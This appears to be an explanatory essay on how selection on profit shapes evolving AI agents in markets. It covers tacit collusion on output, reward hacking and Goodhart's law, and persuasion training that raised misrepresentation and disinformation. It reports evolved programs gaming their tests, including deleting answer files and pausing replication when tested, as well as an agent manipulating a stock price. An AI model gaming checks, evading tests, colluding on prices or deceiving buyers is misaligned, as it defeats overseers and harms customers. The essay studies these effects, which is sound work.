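One such detail is how a firm scores strings it hasn't used. Protopapas and colleagues explain that firms in Arifovic's algorithms tend to maximise profit as if the price were fixed. At the Nash outcome in the two-firm market, a firm produces 40 units at a margin of 40 and earns 1,600. At that margin, a 60-unit string appears to earn 2,400, but actually producing 60 would cut the margin to 20 and the profit to 1,200. A firm that scores its strings at the last price therefore keeps expanding until the margin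 is gone, even if it never looks at a rival. Individual learning from simulated profits can thus lead to the competitive outcome.

Protopapas and colleagues found the opposite exception. They gave each firm its own population of strings, but pooled all the strings whenever they bred a new generation. In their simulations of markets with four firms and with twenty, this pooled version often reached the Nash outcome, and the version that kept the populations separate never did. They note that Vriend's individual learners had reached Nash only in total output and price, while the firms' own strategies differed.

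Pooling probably worked here because it weakened the effect of spite. Strings from the same pool met different opponents in different rounds, so a string that harmed its opponents harmed only a small part of the pool. The same thing happens when a loop copies between separate markets. Suppose 20 firms sell in ten two-firm markets, each producing 40. One firm moves to 50 and earns 1,500. Its rival earns 1,200, but the other 18 firms still earn 1,600, so the change won't spread to firms that copy the top earners.

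If the loop compares each firm with the average of all the others, the effect of spite depends on the number of firms. With N firms selling in pairs, the direct rival makes up 1/(N − 1) of the comparison group, which corresponds to k = −1/(N − 1) in the earlier formula:

| Firms in the comparison | Output per firm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 20 | 40.7 |

Population size is therefore an economic assumption as well as a technical setting. *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design in the cournot oligopoly* criticises the common practice of deriving a genetic algorithm's settings from the economic model's parameters. For instance, a market with four firms would get a population of four strings, whether or not that is enough for the algorithm to search well.

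### Changing only the measure

*Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents* (Kimbrough and Murphy, 2009) kept the learning rule the same and changed the measure of success. The rule, Probe and Adjust, requires no knowledge of demand or rivals' output. In each round, a firm produces a random quantity within 3 units of its base quantity. After 30 rounds, it compares its average result from the rounds above the base with its average from the rounds below, and moves the base 0.7 units in the better direction.

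Two firms with no costs sold at a price of 400 minus twice their total output. In this market, total output is 133.3 units at the Nash equilibrium and 100 under monopoly. When each firm measured success by its own profit, total output averaged 133.3 over 100 runs. When both used the profit of the whole industry, it averaged 100.1, although the firms sent no messages and made no threats.

Kimbrough and Murphy also scored firms on mixtures of their own profit and the two firms' average profit, and the formula for k predicts the results well. If half a firm's score is its own profit and half is the average, its own profit has a total weight of 3/4 and its rival's 1/4, so k = 1/3. In their market the predicted total is 400/(3 + k), or 120, and a typical run gave 120.8. With a weight of only 10% on the average, the prediction is 131.0, and the runs averaged 131.3.

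A firm that includes its rival's profit in its score is easy to exploit. A firm using the half-and-half mixture earned about 7,380, while a rival that considered only its own profit earned about 11,025. A firm that considered only industry profit did even worse against a self-interested rival. It kept cutting its output to support the price until it left the market, and the rival then earned the entire monopoly profit.

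To prevent this, Kimbrough and Murphy added a condition about market share. A firm using this version raises its output if it is producing noticeably less than the average firm, and otherwise adjusts to increase industry profit. Average profits were roughly as follows, with the row firm's profit first:

| | Rival considers own profit | Rival considers industry profit and its share |
|---|---|---|
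| Firm considers own profit | 8,900, 8,900 | 9,000, 8,800 |
| Firm considers industry profit and its share | 8,800, 9,000 | 10,000, 10,000 |

If both firms use the same measure, neither wants to switch alone, so either arrangement can last. The share-based measure also carries little risk. On these figures, it is the better choice if a firm thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that its rival uses it too.

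If profit determines which measure spreads, the result again depends on which firms are compared. When two firms in one market use different measures, the self-interested firm earns 9,000 and the share-based firm earns 8,800, so copying the higher earner spreads self-interest. In a large population of firms paired at random, share-based firms earn more on average once they make up more than an eleventh of the population, and their measure then takes over.

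The share-based measure also kept prices high with many firms. Ten firms using it produced about 102 units in total, compared with a Nash total of 181.8. By contrast, Kimbrough and Murphy cite experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues in which pairs of people restricted output somewhat, but groups of four or five produced more than the Nash total. The simulated firms had an advantage over people because they agreed on what share was fair. Kimbrough and Murphy note that if each firm had thought it deserved 5% more than the average, the firms would have fought for market share until they made losses.

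### When firms can change how they learn

Firms may also change how they learn if another way seems to work better. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) studies Cournot firms that can switch between two rules. An imitator copies the quantity that earned the most in the previous round. A best responder chooses the quantity that would have maximized its own profit in that round, given what the others produced.

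There was good reason to expect imitators to win. Suppose an imitator produces 60 units in the two-firm market. The best response is 30, which leaves a margin of 30 per unit, so the imitator earns 1,800 and the best responder 900. The imitator won't copy a less profitable firm, and the best responder can't improve on 30, so neither changes its output. Burkhard Schipper proved in 2009 that imitators earn more on average in the long run when both types are present and keep their rules. He conjectured that imitators would take over if firms could change rules according to past performance and did so rarely enough.

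In the model of Ding and colleagues, a firm that reconsiders its rule looks at the average profit each firm has made since it last chose a rule, up to a maximum number of rounds. It may then adopt the rule of the firm with the highest average. It can adopt a rule that no firm is using only by mistake. All firms eventually use the same rule, which can be either of the two.

To see how best response can spread, suppose two imitators have each produced 60 units and earned nothing for nine rounds. Firm 1 then switches to best response by mistake and cuts its output to 30. It earns 900 and firm 2 earns 1,800. Best response now averages 900 over one round, while imitation averages 180 over ten. If firm 2 reconsiders now, it will switch to best response, even though imitation is currently earning twice as much. Imitation would have the higher average only after firm 2 had earned 1,800 for ten rounds.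 Once both firms use best response, they settle at 40 units each.

The switch can also happen without this confusion of good and bad periods. If firm 1 changes its rule before it changes its output, both firms have the same average profit, and firm 2 may adopt either rule. A similar tie leads back to imitation. If one of two best responders at 40 units becomes an imitator by mistake, it still produces 40, and the other may become an imitator too.

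Which outcomes survive depends on how often firms make each kind of mistake. Firms choose a wrong quantity with a small probability ε and a wrong rule with probability ε^η, where η is at least 1. For example, if ε is 1 in 100 and η is 2, mistakes in rules have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Ding and colleagues work out which outcomes keep a positive share of the time as ε approaches zero:

| Mistakes in rules | Firms that are all best responders | Firms that are all imitators |
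|---|---|---|
| Rarer than in quantities | Nash quantity | Walrasian quantity |
| Equally frequent, two firms | Nash quantity | Any common quantity from Nash to a level above Walrasian |
| Equally frequent, three or more firms | Nash quantity | Any common quantity from zero to a level above Walrasian |

Imitators who all produce 40 units need just one mistake in quantity to move to 60. To return to 40, they have to either temporarily switch to best response, which takes a mistake in rules, or make several mistakes in quantity at once. If mistakes in rules are much rarer, they spend almost no time at 40. If both kinds are equally frequent, reaching 40 is about as easy as leaving it, so they spend part of their time there.

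With two firms, imitators who start from the Nash quantity of 40 units can't reach the collusive quantity of 30, because they only copy a quantity if it makes q(120 − q) larger. This expression equals 3,200 at both 40 and 80 units, and 2,700 at 30. The surviving quantities therefore run from 40 to 80. Ding and colleagues prove that one mistake in rules does not let the firms move below the Nash quantity either.

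A third firm makes it possible. The margin is still 120 minus total output, and each unit costs 60 to make, so the price can fall well below cost. Three imitators each produce 30 units, the Nash quantity for three firms, and each earns a profit of 900.

1. One firm jumps to 55 by mistake. The margin drops to 5, so it earns 275 and the others earn 150. They copy it, and each firm then loses 2,475.
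2. One firm cuts to 20 by mistake. The margin is now −10, so it loses 200 and the others lose 550. They copy it.

Each of the three firms now produces 20 units, which is the monopoly outcome, and earns 1,200. With only two firms, such a deep cut would make the margin positive again, and the larger firm would earn more.

Ding and colleagues give an example with four firms, where the collusive quantity is 10 units, the Nash quantity 15 and the Walrasian quantity 18. When both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, imitators can be found producing any whole number of units from 0 to 60. The collusive quantity is one of the 61 that survive, but no firm defends it by punishing rivals that expand, and one mistake in quantity is enough to end it.

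These results contradict the idea that only imitators can remain in the long run. They don't show how much time firms spend as best responders, since the theorem identifies only which outcomes keep a positive share of the time. If firms reconsider their rules very rarely, an imitator that has fallen behind on average will usually have time to catch up before anyone switches. Schipper's conjecture may therefore be nearly right in the case he had in mind.

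### Choosing what to copy, from whom and on which score

Theorems about vanishingly rare mistakes apply only roughly to evolved language-model agents, because a typical loop alters every new copy and runs for a limited number of rounds. But the comparisons that produce high or low prices don't depend on mistakes being rare. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, one agent's answers did not affect what another was paid, so own profit and relative profit ranked the agents the same. The two rankings can differ when agents compete for the same buyers.

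Consider a vendor that supplies pricing agents to competing shops. In the two-firm market, its choice of selection procedure would have these effects:

| What the vendor does | Output per firm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent that earned more in the market to its rival | 60 | 0 |
| Tests variants for each shop separately, on that shop's realised profit | 40 | 40 |
| Scores every variant on the average profit of both shops | 30 | 60 |

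The last row assumes that the shops split output evenly. The vendor would also get this result by giving both shops the same variant and scoring it on either shop's profit, as when two language-model sellers share one evolving prompt. Any change to the variant then affects both shops equally, so each earns q(120 − 2q), which is highest at q = 30.

A vendor might well see average profit across its customers as the natural measure of a good product. Using that measure would also cost buyers the most, even if no prompt mentioned rivals or high prices.

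## Reward hacking and the decline of qualities the market does not pay for

Profit doesn't measure any quality that buyers want but don't pay for, perhaps because they can't check it. If a loop selects agents on profit alone, such a quality can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. Some of these declines are reward hacking, because the agents score well without doing the job.

### Hackable measures

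The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy, the score that the optimiser uses, with the true reward, which reflects what people want. Let J₁ be a strategy's average score on the proxy and J₂ its average score on the true reward. The two measures are hackable if the available strategies include some π and π′ such that

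J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, a change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives one point for the attic and one for the bedroom, the robot can't hack it. If it gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

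Even the safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If all random strategies are available, two measures are unhackable only if they rank every strategy identically or one of them gives every strategy the same score. If the list of strategies is finite, some informative and unhackable proxy always exists, provided a technical condition holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that condition in a correction to the theorem. Evolving language-model agents are closer to the first case, because their answers vary at random and mutation keeps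 adding new prompts.

The definition is strict, because one bad pair makes a measure hackable even if the optimiser would never come across it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Their definition starts from a reference strategy, such as the one already in use, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that strategy. Such a proxy is hackable if the strategy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference strategy.

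### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal it is meant to track.

*Regressional* Goodhart affects any inexact measure, because noise makes luck look like skill. Suppose agents' true average profits are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and luck adds noise with the same standard deviation. An agent that shows a profit of 120 then has an expected true profit of only 110.

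In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions fails at extreme values. The coffee-pricing agents of Marks and colleagues made extra profit at prices above the historical menu. This may be an example, because the sales model was based on little evidence about how customers would react to those prices.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes and changes the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the class average, but the students don't learn any more as a result.

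*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Only the adversarial version of Goodhart's law requires someone who responds to the measure for private gain. Noise and extreme values can make a measure unreliable under selection alone, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as one such form of selection.

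Selection on profit can have unwelcome results that are not reward hacks. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier and undercuts its rivals until they go bankrupt is doing what selection on profit was supposed to encourage. An agent that misreads an order and ships the wrong goods has made an error, which will usually cost it money. A *correlated trait* changes because it is linked to the trait under selection, though nothing rewards the change itself. For example, agents selected for checking their work may also write longer explanations. Such a change can be harmless, but if the linked trait is the quality of the work, a decline in quality may be hard to distinguish from reward hacking.

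### Programs that passed the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised their makers. Several concern GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it, using the number of passed tests as fitness. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

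In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files. The tests then gave perfect scores to that program and to all its competitors.

In a 1997 student tournament, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network that had evolved to place a piece very far away. Its opponents expanded their internal map of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. An evolutionary loop that counted only sales would similarly reward a seller for crashing its rivals' websites.

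Evolution can also get around a check meant to stop it. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

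Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

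Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common such cases are. An experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, gives a rough idea. Pan's team built imperfect reward functions for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. But the team designed those functions to study the problem, so a typical measure might be better or worse.

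### Traders in simulated markets

An agent that evolves in a simulated market can profit from any flaw in the simulation, as the coffee agents did before the program limited sales. The result of the stock-trading experiment in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) is harder to attribute to a programming mistake.

Mizuta's genetic algorithm evolved lists of 800 actions, each one to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The market had 900 other simulated investors, who based their orders on the stock's fixed fundamental value, recent price trends and random noise. The algorithm kept 10,000 lists, selected them by profit and ran for 1,500 generations, for a total of 15 million simulated markets.

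The agent following the best list began by buying heavily, which pushed the price up. The other investors took the rise as a reason to buy, so the price kept climbing even as the agent bought less. The agent then sold its shares for more than it had paid. Mizuta notes that this is market manipulation, which many countries prohibit. He had not given the algorithm any trading strategy to start from.

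He also ran the evolution with prices that didn't react to the agent's orders, as in a test on historical data. The winning list then mostly bought the stock when it was priced below its fundamental value. An agent evolved on fixed prices can't learn to move the price.

Mizuta ran the experiment only once. The other investors used the same random numbers in every simulation, so the winning list was fitted to one sequence of events, and he acknowledges that it could not be tested on new data. Still, the basic scheme needs only trend-following investors, which real markets have. If the agent's builder wanted legal profits, the measure was incomplete because it did not account for legality.

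Strategies evolved in a simulator sometimes work outside it. In *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019) evolved neural-network traders for profit in simulated markets with a changing mix of six other kinds of trader. They then ran the best networks on real foreign-exchange prices and report consistent profits in a variety of conditions. A strategy that depended entirely on faults in the simulation would probably have failed. Because the prices were historical, however, the test couldn't show whether any of the networks would try to manipulate a live market.

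Limiting the number of strategies may not be enough to make a simulator safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves an impossibility result for imperfect world models similar to the one for proxies, but it offers no matching guarantee for finite lists of strategies.

### A market that charged for words

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues contained no bug to exploit, and the quality of the answers still collapsed. Its agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The table gives averages over ten runs of each market and of the neutral control without payments:

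| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The changes are statistically significant in both paying markets but not in the neutral control. Pilgrim and colleagues also compared the final rounds with the neutral control. They could attribute the two changes in accuracy and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use in the market that fined errors.

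The payment rules explain why selection worked in opposite directions. With a fine of 500 for each error and a fee of 100 for each answer, an agent with accuracy a earns on average

100 − 500(1 − a) = 500a − 400

per round. It breaks even at an accuracy of 80%. At the initial 37% it loses 215, and at the final 94% it earns 70.

Where tokens cost one unit each, an agent that writes t tokens earns 100 − t, regardless of accuracy. An agent that starts with 1,000 units and uses 309 tokens per answer loses 209 a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. At 160 tokens, it loses 60 a round and lasts until the seventeenth. The average agent was therefore still unprofitable at the end, but a market can select strongly for smaller losses.

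Accuracy fell because the agents needed tokens to do the arithmetic. Language models solve such problems much better when they write out intermediate steps. Average token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, with similar correlations within each condition, including the neutral one. The link was therefore already present in the model rather than created by selection.

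The prompts show how the agents came to work differently. In the market that fined errors, late prompts included "Work through each problem step by step" and "you think out loud". Where tokens cost money, they included "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation" and "Silence is mandatory".

The token charge also eliminated most of the population's diversity. The neutral control replaced two agents per round, almost exactly as many as went bankrupt under the token charge, yet it kept about five times as many founding lineages. Turnover alone can't explain that difference. The market that fined errors replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so mutation had fewer chances to change prompts there than in the neutral control.

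### Selection and mutation in one equation

The neutral control suggests that mutation alone might have raised accuracy. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides a change exactly into the part due to selection and the part due to everything that happens in copying. Economists have used it to study how populations of firms change, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020).

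The clearest derivation for this purpose is by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let z be a trait such as accuracy, and let w be the number of descendants that a variant leaves, counting the variant itself if it survives. Let Δz be the average difference in the trait between a variant and its descendants. With bars for population averages, the equation is

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

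The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more descendants, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term is the average change in the trait during copying, including any mutation bias, with more weight on variants that leave more descendants.

For a small example, imagine a population in which half the prompts are terse and half are careful:

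| Prompt | Tokens | Accuracy | Descendants per prompt | Accuracy of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 100 | 10% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Careful | 300 | 70% | 0.5 | 78% |

Average accuracy starts at 40%. The average number of descendants is 1, so the population stays the same size. If copies were exact, three quarters of the new population would have 10% accuracy and one quarter would have 70%, for an average of 25%. Selection therefore contributes −15 percentage points. The copying term is half of 1.5 × 4 plus half of 0.5 × 8, or +5 points. The total change is −10 points, which gives the new average of 30%.

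In a neutral control, where every prompt leaves one descendant, mutation would raise accuracy by 6 points without any selection. In the market, mutation adds only 5 points because fewer of the careful prompts, which gain most from mutation, are copied. Subtracting the neutral change from the market change would therefore put the effect of selection at −16 points instead of the correct −15. A neutral control is a good check for mutation bias, but it doesn't measure that bias exactly when selection changes which prompts become parents.

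The equation also shows how accuracy can fall when only tokens affect survival. In the example, each extra token costs a prompt 1/200 of a descendant, so

Cov(w, accuracy) = −(1/200) · Cov(tokens, accuracy)

The covariance between tokens and accuracy is 3,000, which again gives −15. If tokens and accuracy were unrelated, selection for fewer tokens would not affect accuracy.

Selection and mutation can push a trait in opposite directions for a long time. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes populations that settle where the two effects cancel. If mutation by rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, it could keep token use above the level that selection alone would produce. This might be one reason the average agent still wrote 160 tokens when it needed to write fewer than 100 to make a profit, though 25 rounds may simply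 have been too few.

Frank considers the Price equation useful because it separates effects that are otherwise easy to confuse. He agrees that it is a mathematical identity, which some critics call a tautology. The equation can't predict the next generation without further information, such as how many descendants each new variant will leave. Since Pilgrim and colleagues recorded the parent of every agent, someone could use their data to calculate both terms of the equation for each round.

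### Hacking without knowing the rule

Pilgrim and colleagues write that the collapse in accuracy "looks somewhat like reward hacking" but do not adopt the term. They had not specified a reward function, and the agents didn't know the payment rules, so they could not have looked for loopholes in them. If reward hacking means an individual agent exploiting a specification, it did not happen here.

The formal definition has no such requirement. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how an optimiser searches, and call a proxy hackable if it can improve while the true reward gets worse. In the example above, a terse prompt breaks even at 10% accuracy, while a careful one loses 200 units a round at 70%, so profit and accuracy are a hackable pair. The sorting program that returned an empty list had no information about its tests either, and most people would readily call that a hack.

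A hackable measure makes reward hacking possible, but whether the collapse counts as reward hacking depends on what the payments were for. A deployer who cared only about profit would have no complaint about the measure, since the evolved agents did lose less money. A customer who paid 100 per answer and got a wrong one nine times out of ten would object. The founding prompt described an arithmetic-answering service, so it seems reasonable to regard correct answers as the job.

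The collapse would probably not count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward at the start. In the token market, agents that wrote more were usually more accurate but earned less, so profit was a bad guide to accuracy from the beginning. One could then attribute the collapse to a bad payment rule, since selection favored the agents that earned the most under it.

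The collapse is best described as a correlated change that led to reward hacking, which correlated changes don't always do. When the market fined errors, any rise in token use caused by selection would also have been a correlated change, but the agents did their job better. Under the token charge, agents saved money by writing less, and because writing was linked to accuracy, this meant leaving out the work.

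If this explanation is right, searching the agents' transcripts for a plan to cheat would find nothing. Giving the agents a calculator could let them answer correctly in few words, and charging for tokens might then do little harm.

### Paying for part of the job

Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, after adjusting the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate with one another. Each market also priced only one trait, whereas real buyers may care about both accuracy and cost.

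Their figures allow a rough guess at what a combined market would select for. Let the fine for an error be F and the price of a token be 1. An agent then earns

100 − F(1 − a) − t

A charge for tokens need not ruin accuracy if errors are expensive enough. With a fine of 500, an agent with the final averages from the market that fined errors (94% accuracy and 443 tokens) would lose 373 per round, while a terse agent with those from the token market (10% and 160) would lose 510, so selection would favour the accurate one. The terse agent would lose less if the fine were below about 337, or if it stayed at 500 but buyers noticed fewer than about two thirds of the errors. A prompt somewhere between these two might beat both.

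Economists know this problem from the design of wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks, some of them hard to measure. The worker divides attention among the tasks by weighing pay against effort. If effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, higher pay for that task draws attention away from the rest. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality, or neglect their machines. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

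Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the output well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. They suggest this may explain why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a fixed wage.

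Their worker decides where to cut back, but selection can have the same effect without a decision. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents and require only that an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising an objective. In their model, λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, determines the agent's behaviour. A quality with weight w in the real goal influences the agent with weight (1 − λ)w if it is unmeasured, and λr + (1 − λ)w if it is measured, where r is its weight in the evaluation.

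Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between a measured and an unmeasured quality. Both weights w are 1, r is 1, and effort e produces √e of each quality:

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

A loop that selects only on profit would be near the bottom of the table. Value falls only slightly at first, even though effort on the unmeasured quality has already dropped by more than half in the middle row.

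Wang and Huang argue that the problem becomes worse as agents gain tools, because someone has to check each tool and how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools require at least 55 checks and twenty require at least 210. A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover 91% of the minimum with ten tools and 48% with twenty. How serious this is depends on how many of those interactions matter to customers.

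They prove that an agent under incomplete evaluation gives its principal less than an ideal agent would, but this doesn't mean that an incomplete measure is worse than none. The neutral control in the arithmetic experiment roughly corresponds to a fixed wage, since nothing an agent did affected its survival. Agents in the control ended up less accurate than those in the market that fined errors, but far more accurate than those in the market that charged only for tokens.

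## Winning sales by misleading the buyer

If buyers can't check a seller's claims before they pay, a loop that selects sellers on profit favours persuasive claims, whether or not they are true. A false claim that brings in a sale is a form of reward hacking. If a mutated sales prompt produces exaggerated claims that sell better, the loop will copy that prompt.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the platform fixes the prices. A seller earns $4 on a high-quality product, $1 on a low-quality product described honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product passed off as high-quality. The deceived buyer loses $4. If all three kinds of offer sold equally well, selection on profit would copy the dishonest seller most.

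The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons", that hidden quality can damage a market even when nobody lies. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to buyers and the other half, the lemons, are worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep their cars, and buyers who realise this will pay only $4,000. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) uses a general version of this market, in which each seller knows the quality of her product and better products cost more to make.

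Sellers in Akerlof's model only choose whether to sell, but sellers in an evolving market also adapt their claims, so buyers who learn to distrust one claim may soon meet another. Even true claims can mislead buyers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a lemons market for AI systems in which some poor systems score well in outside tests, which gives their sellers a reason to publish the scores.

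### Training on the message that won

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how optimising for persuasion affects honesty. They trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source text.

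For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and picked one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model only on the message most of them preferred and the reasoning it had written before that message. This is the best-of-N selection described earlier, with N = 2 and a single cycle. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each person's comments.

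El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, so a gain of 6.26 points means it won 56.26% of the choices. GPT-4o judged whether each message was harmful, and the rates are averages of three rounds.

| Task and model | Training | Gain, points | Harmful messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
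| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 0.08 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices and comments | 0.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 6.26 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 2.41 | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97%; populism 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices and comments | 3.04 | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
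| Elections, Llama | Choices | 4.16 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 4.87 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 5.44 | Disinformation 1.66% → 3.97%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.51 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |
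| Social media, Llama | Choices | 2.82 | Disinformation 7.78% → 6.64%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 2.43 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation.

Many of the increases are small. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but that is about five more pitches out of 1,024. Training also brought Qwen almost no gain in sales, so persuasiveness can hardly explain the extra misrepresentation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning itself, as the neutral control did for mutation in the arithmetic market.

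GPT-4o's judgments were also noisy. In three rounds, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's sales pitches, a spread several times larger than the rise after training on choices. The categories are broad too. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any number missing from the source text, even if the number is correct, and as populism if it uses phrases such as "take back".

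### The figures in the abstract

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs gains with harms, but in two of the three tasks the paired figures come from different experiments:

| Task | Gain | Model and training behind the gain | Harm | Model and training behind the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, choices | Misrepresentation +14.0% | Llama, choices and comments |
| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, choices and comments | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | Qwen, choices |
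| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, choices and comments | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3% | Qwen, choices and comments |

The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in sales had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The model with the 4.9-point gain in elections had 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, so correcting the pairs doesn't always make the harm look smaller.

The abstract also calls the first gain an increase in sales, but total sales could not change because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. It gives gains in percentage points but harms in relative terms. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, for example, is 0.32 percentage points.

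El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often than the untrained ones. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight comparisons, but the other kinds of harm fell in seven of twelve comparisons. The effect on sales pitches therefore seems more robust than the effect on social media, though it is small in both versions of the experiment.

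### Did the lies make the sales?

People also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained on choices and comments. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants said the trained model's text would make them more likely to buy, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou report a p-value of 0.00016, which they calculated as if all the choices were independent. But each participant made many choices, and all of them concerned the same 49 products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

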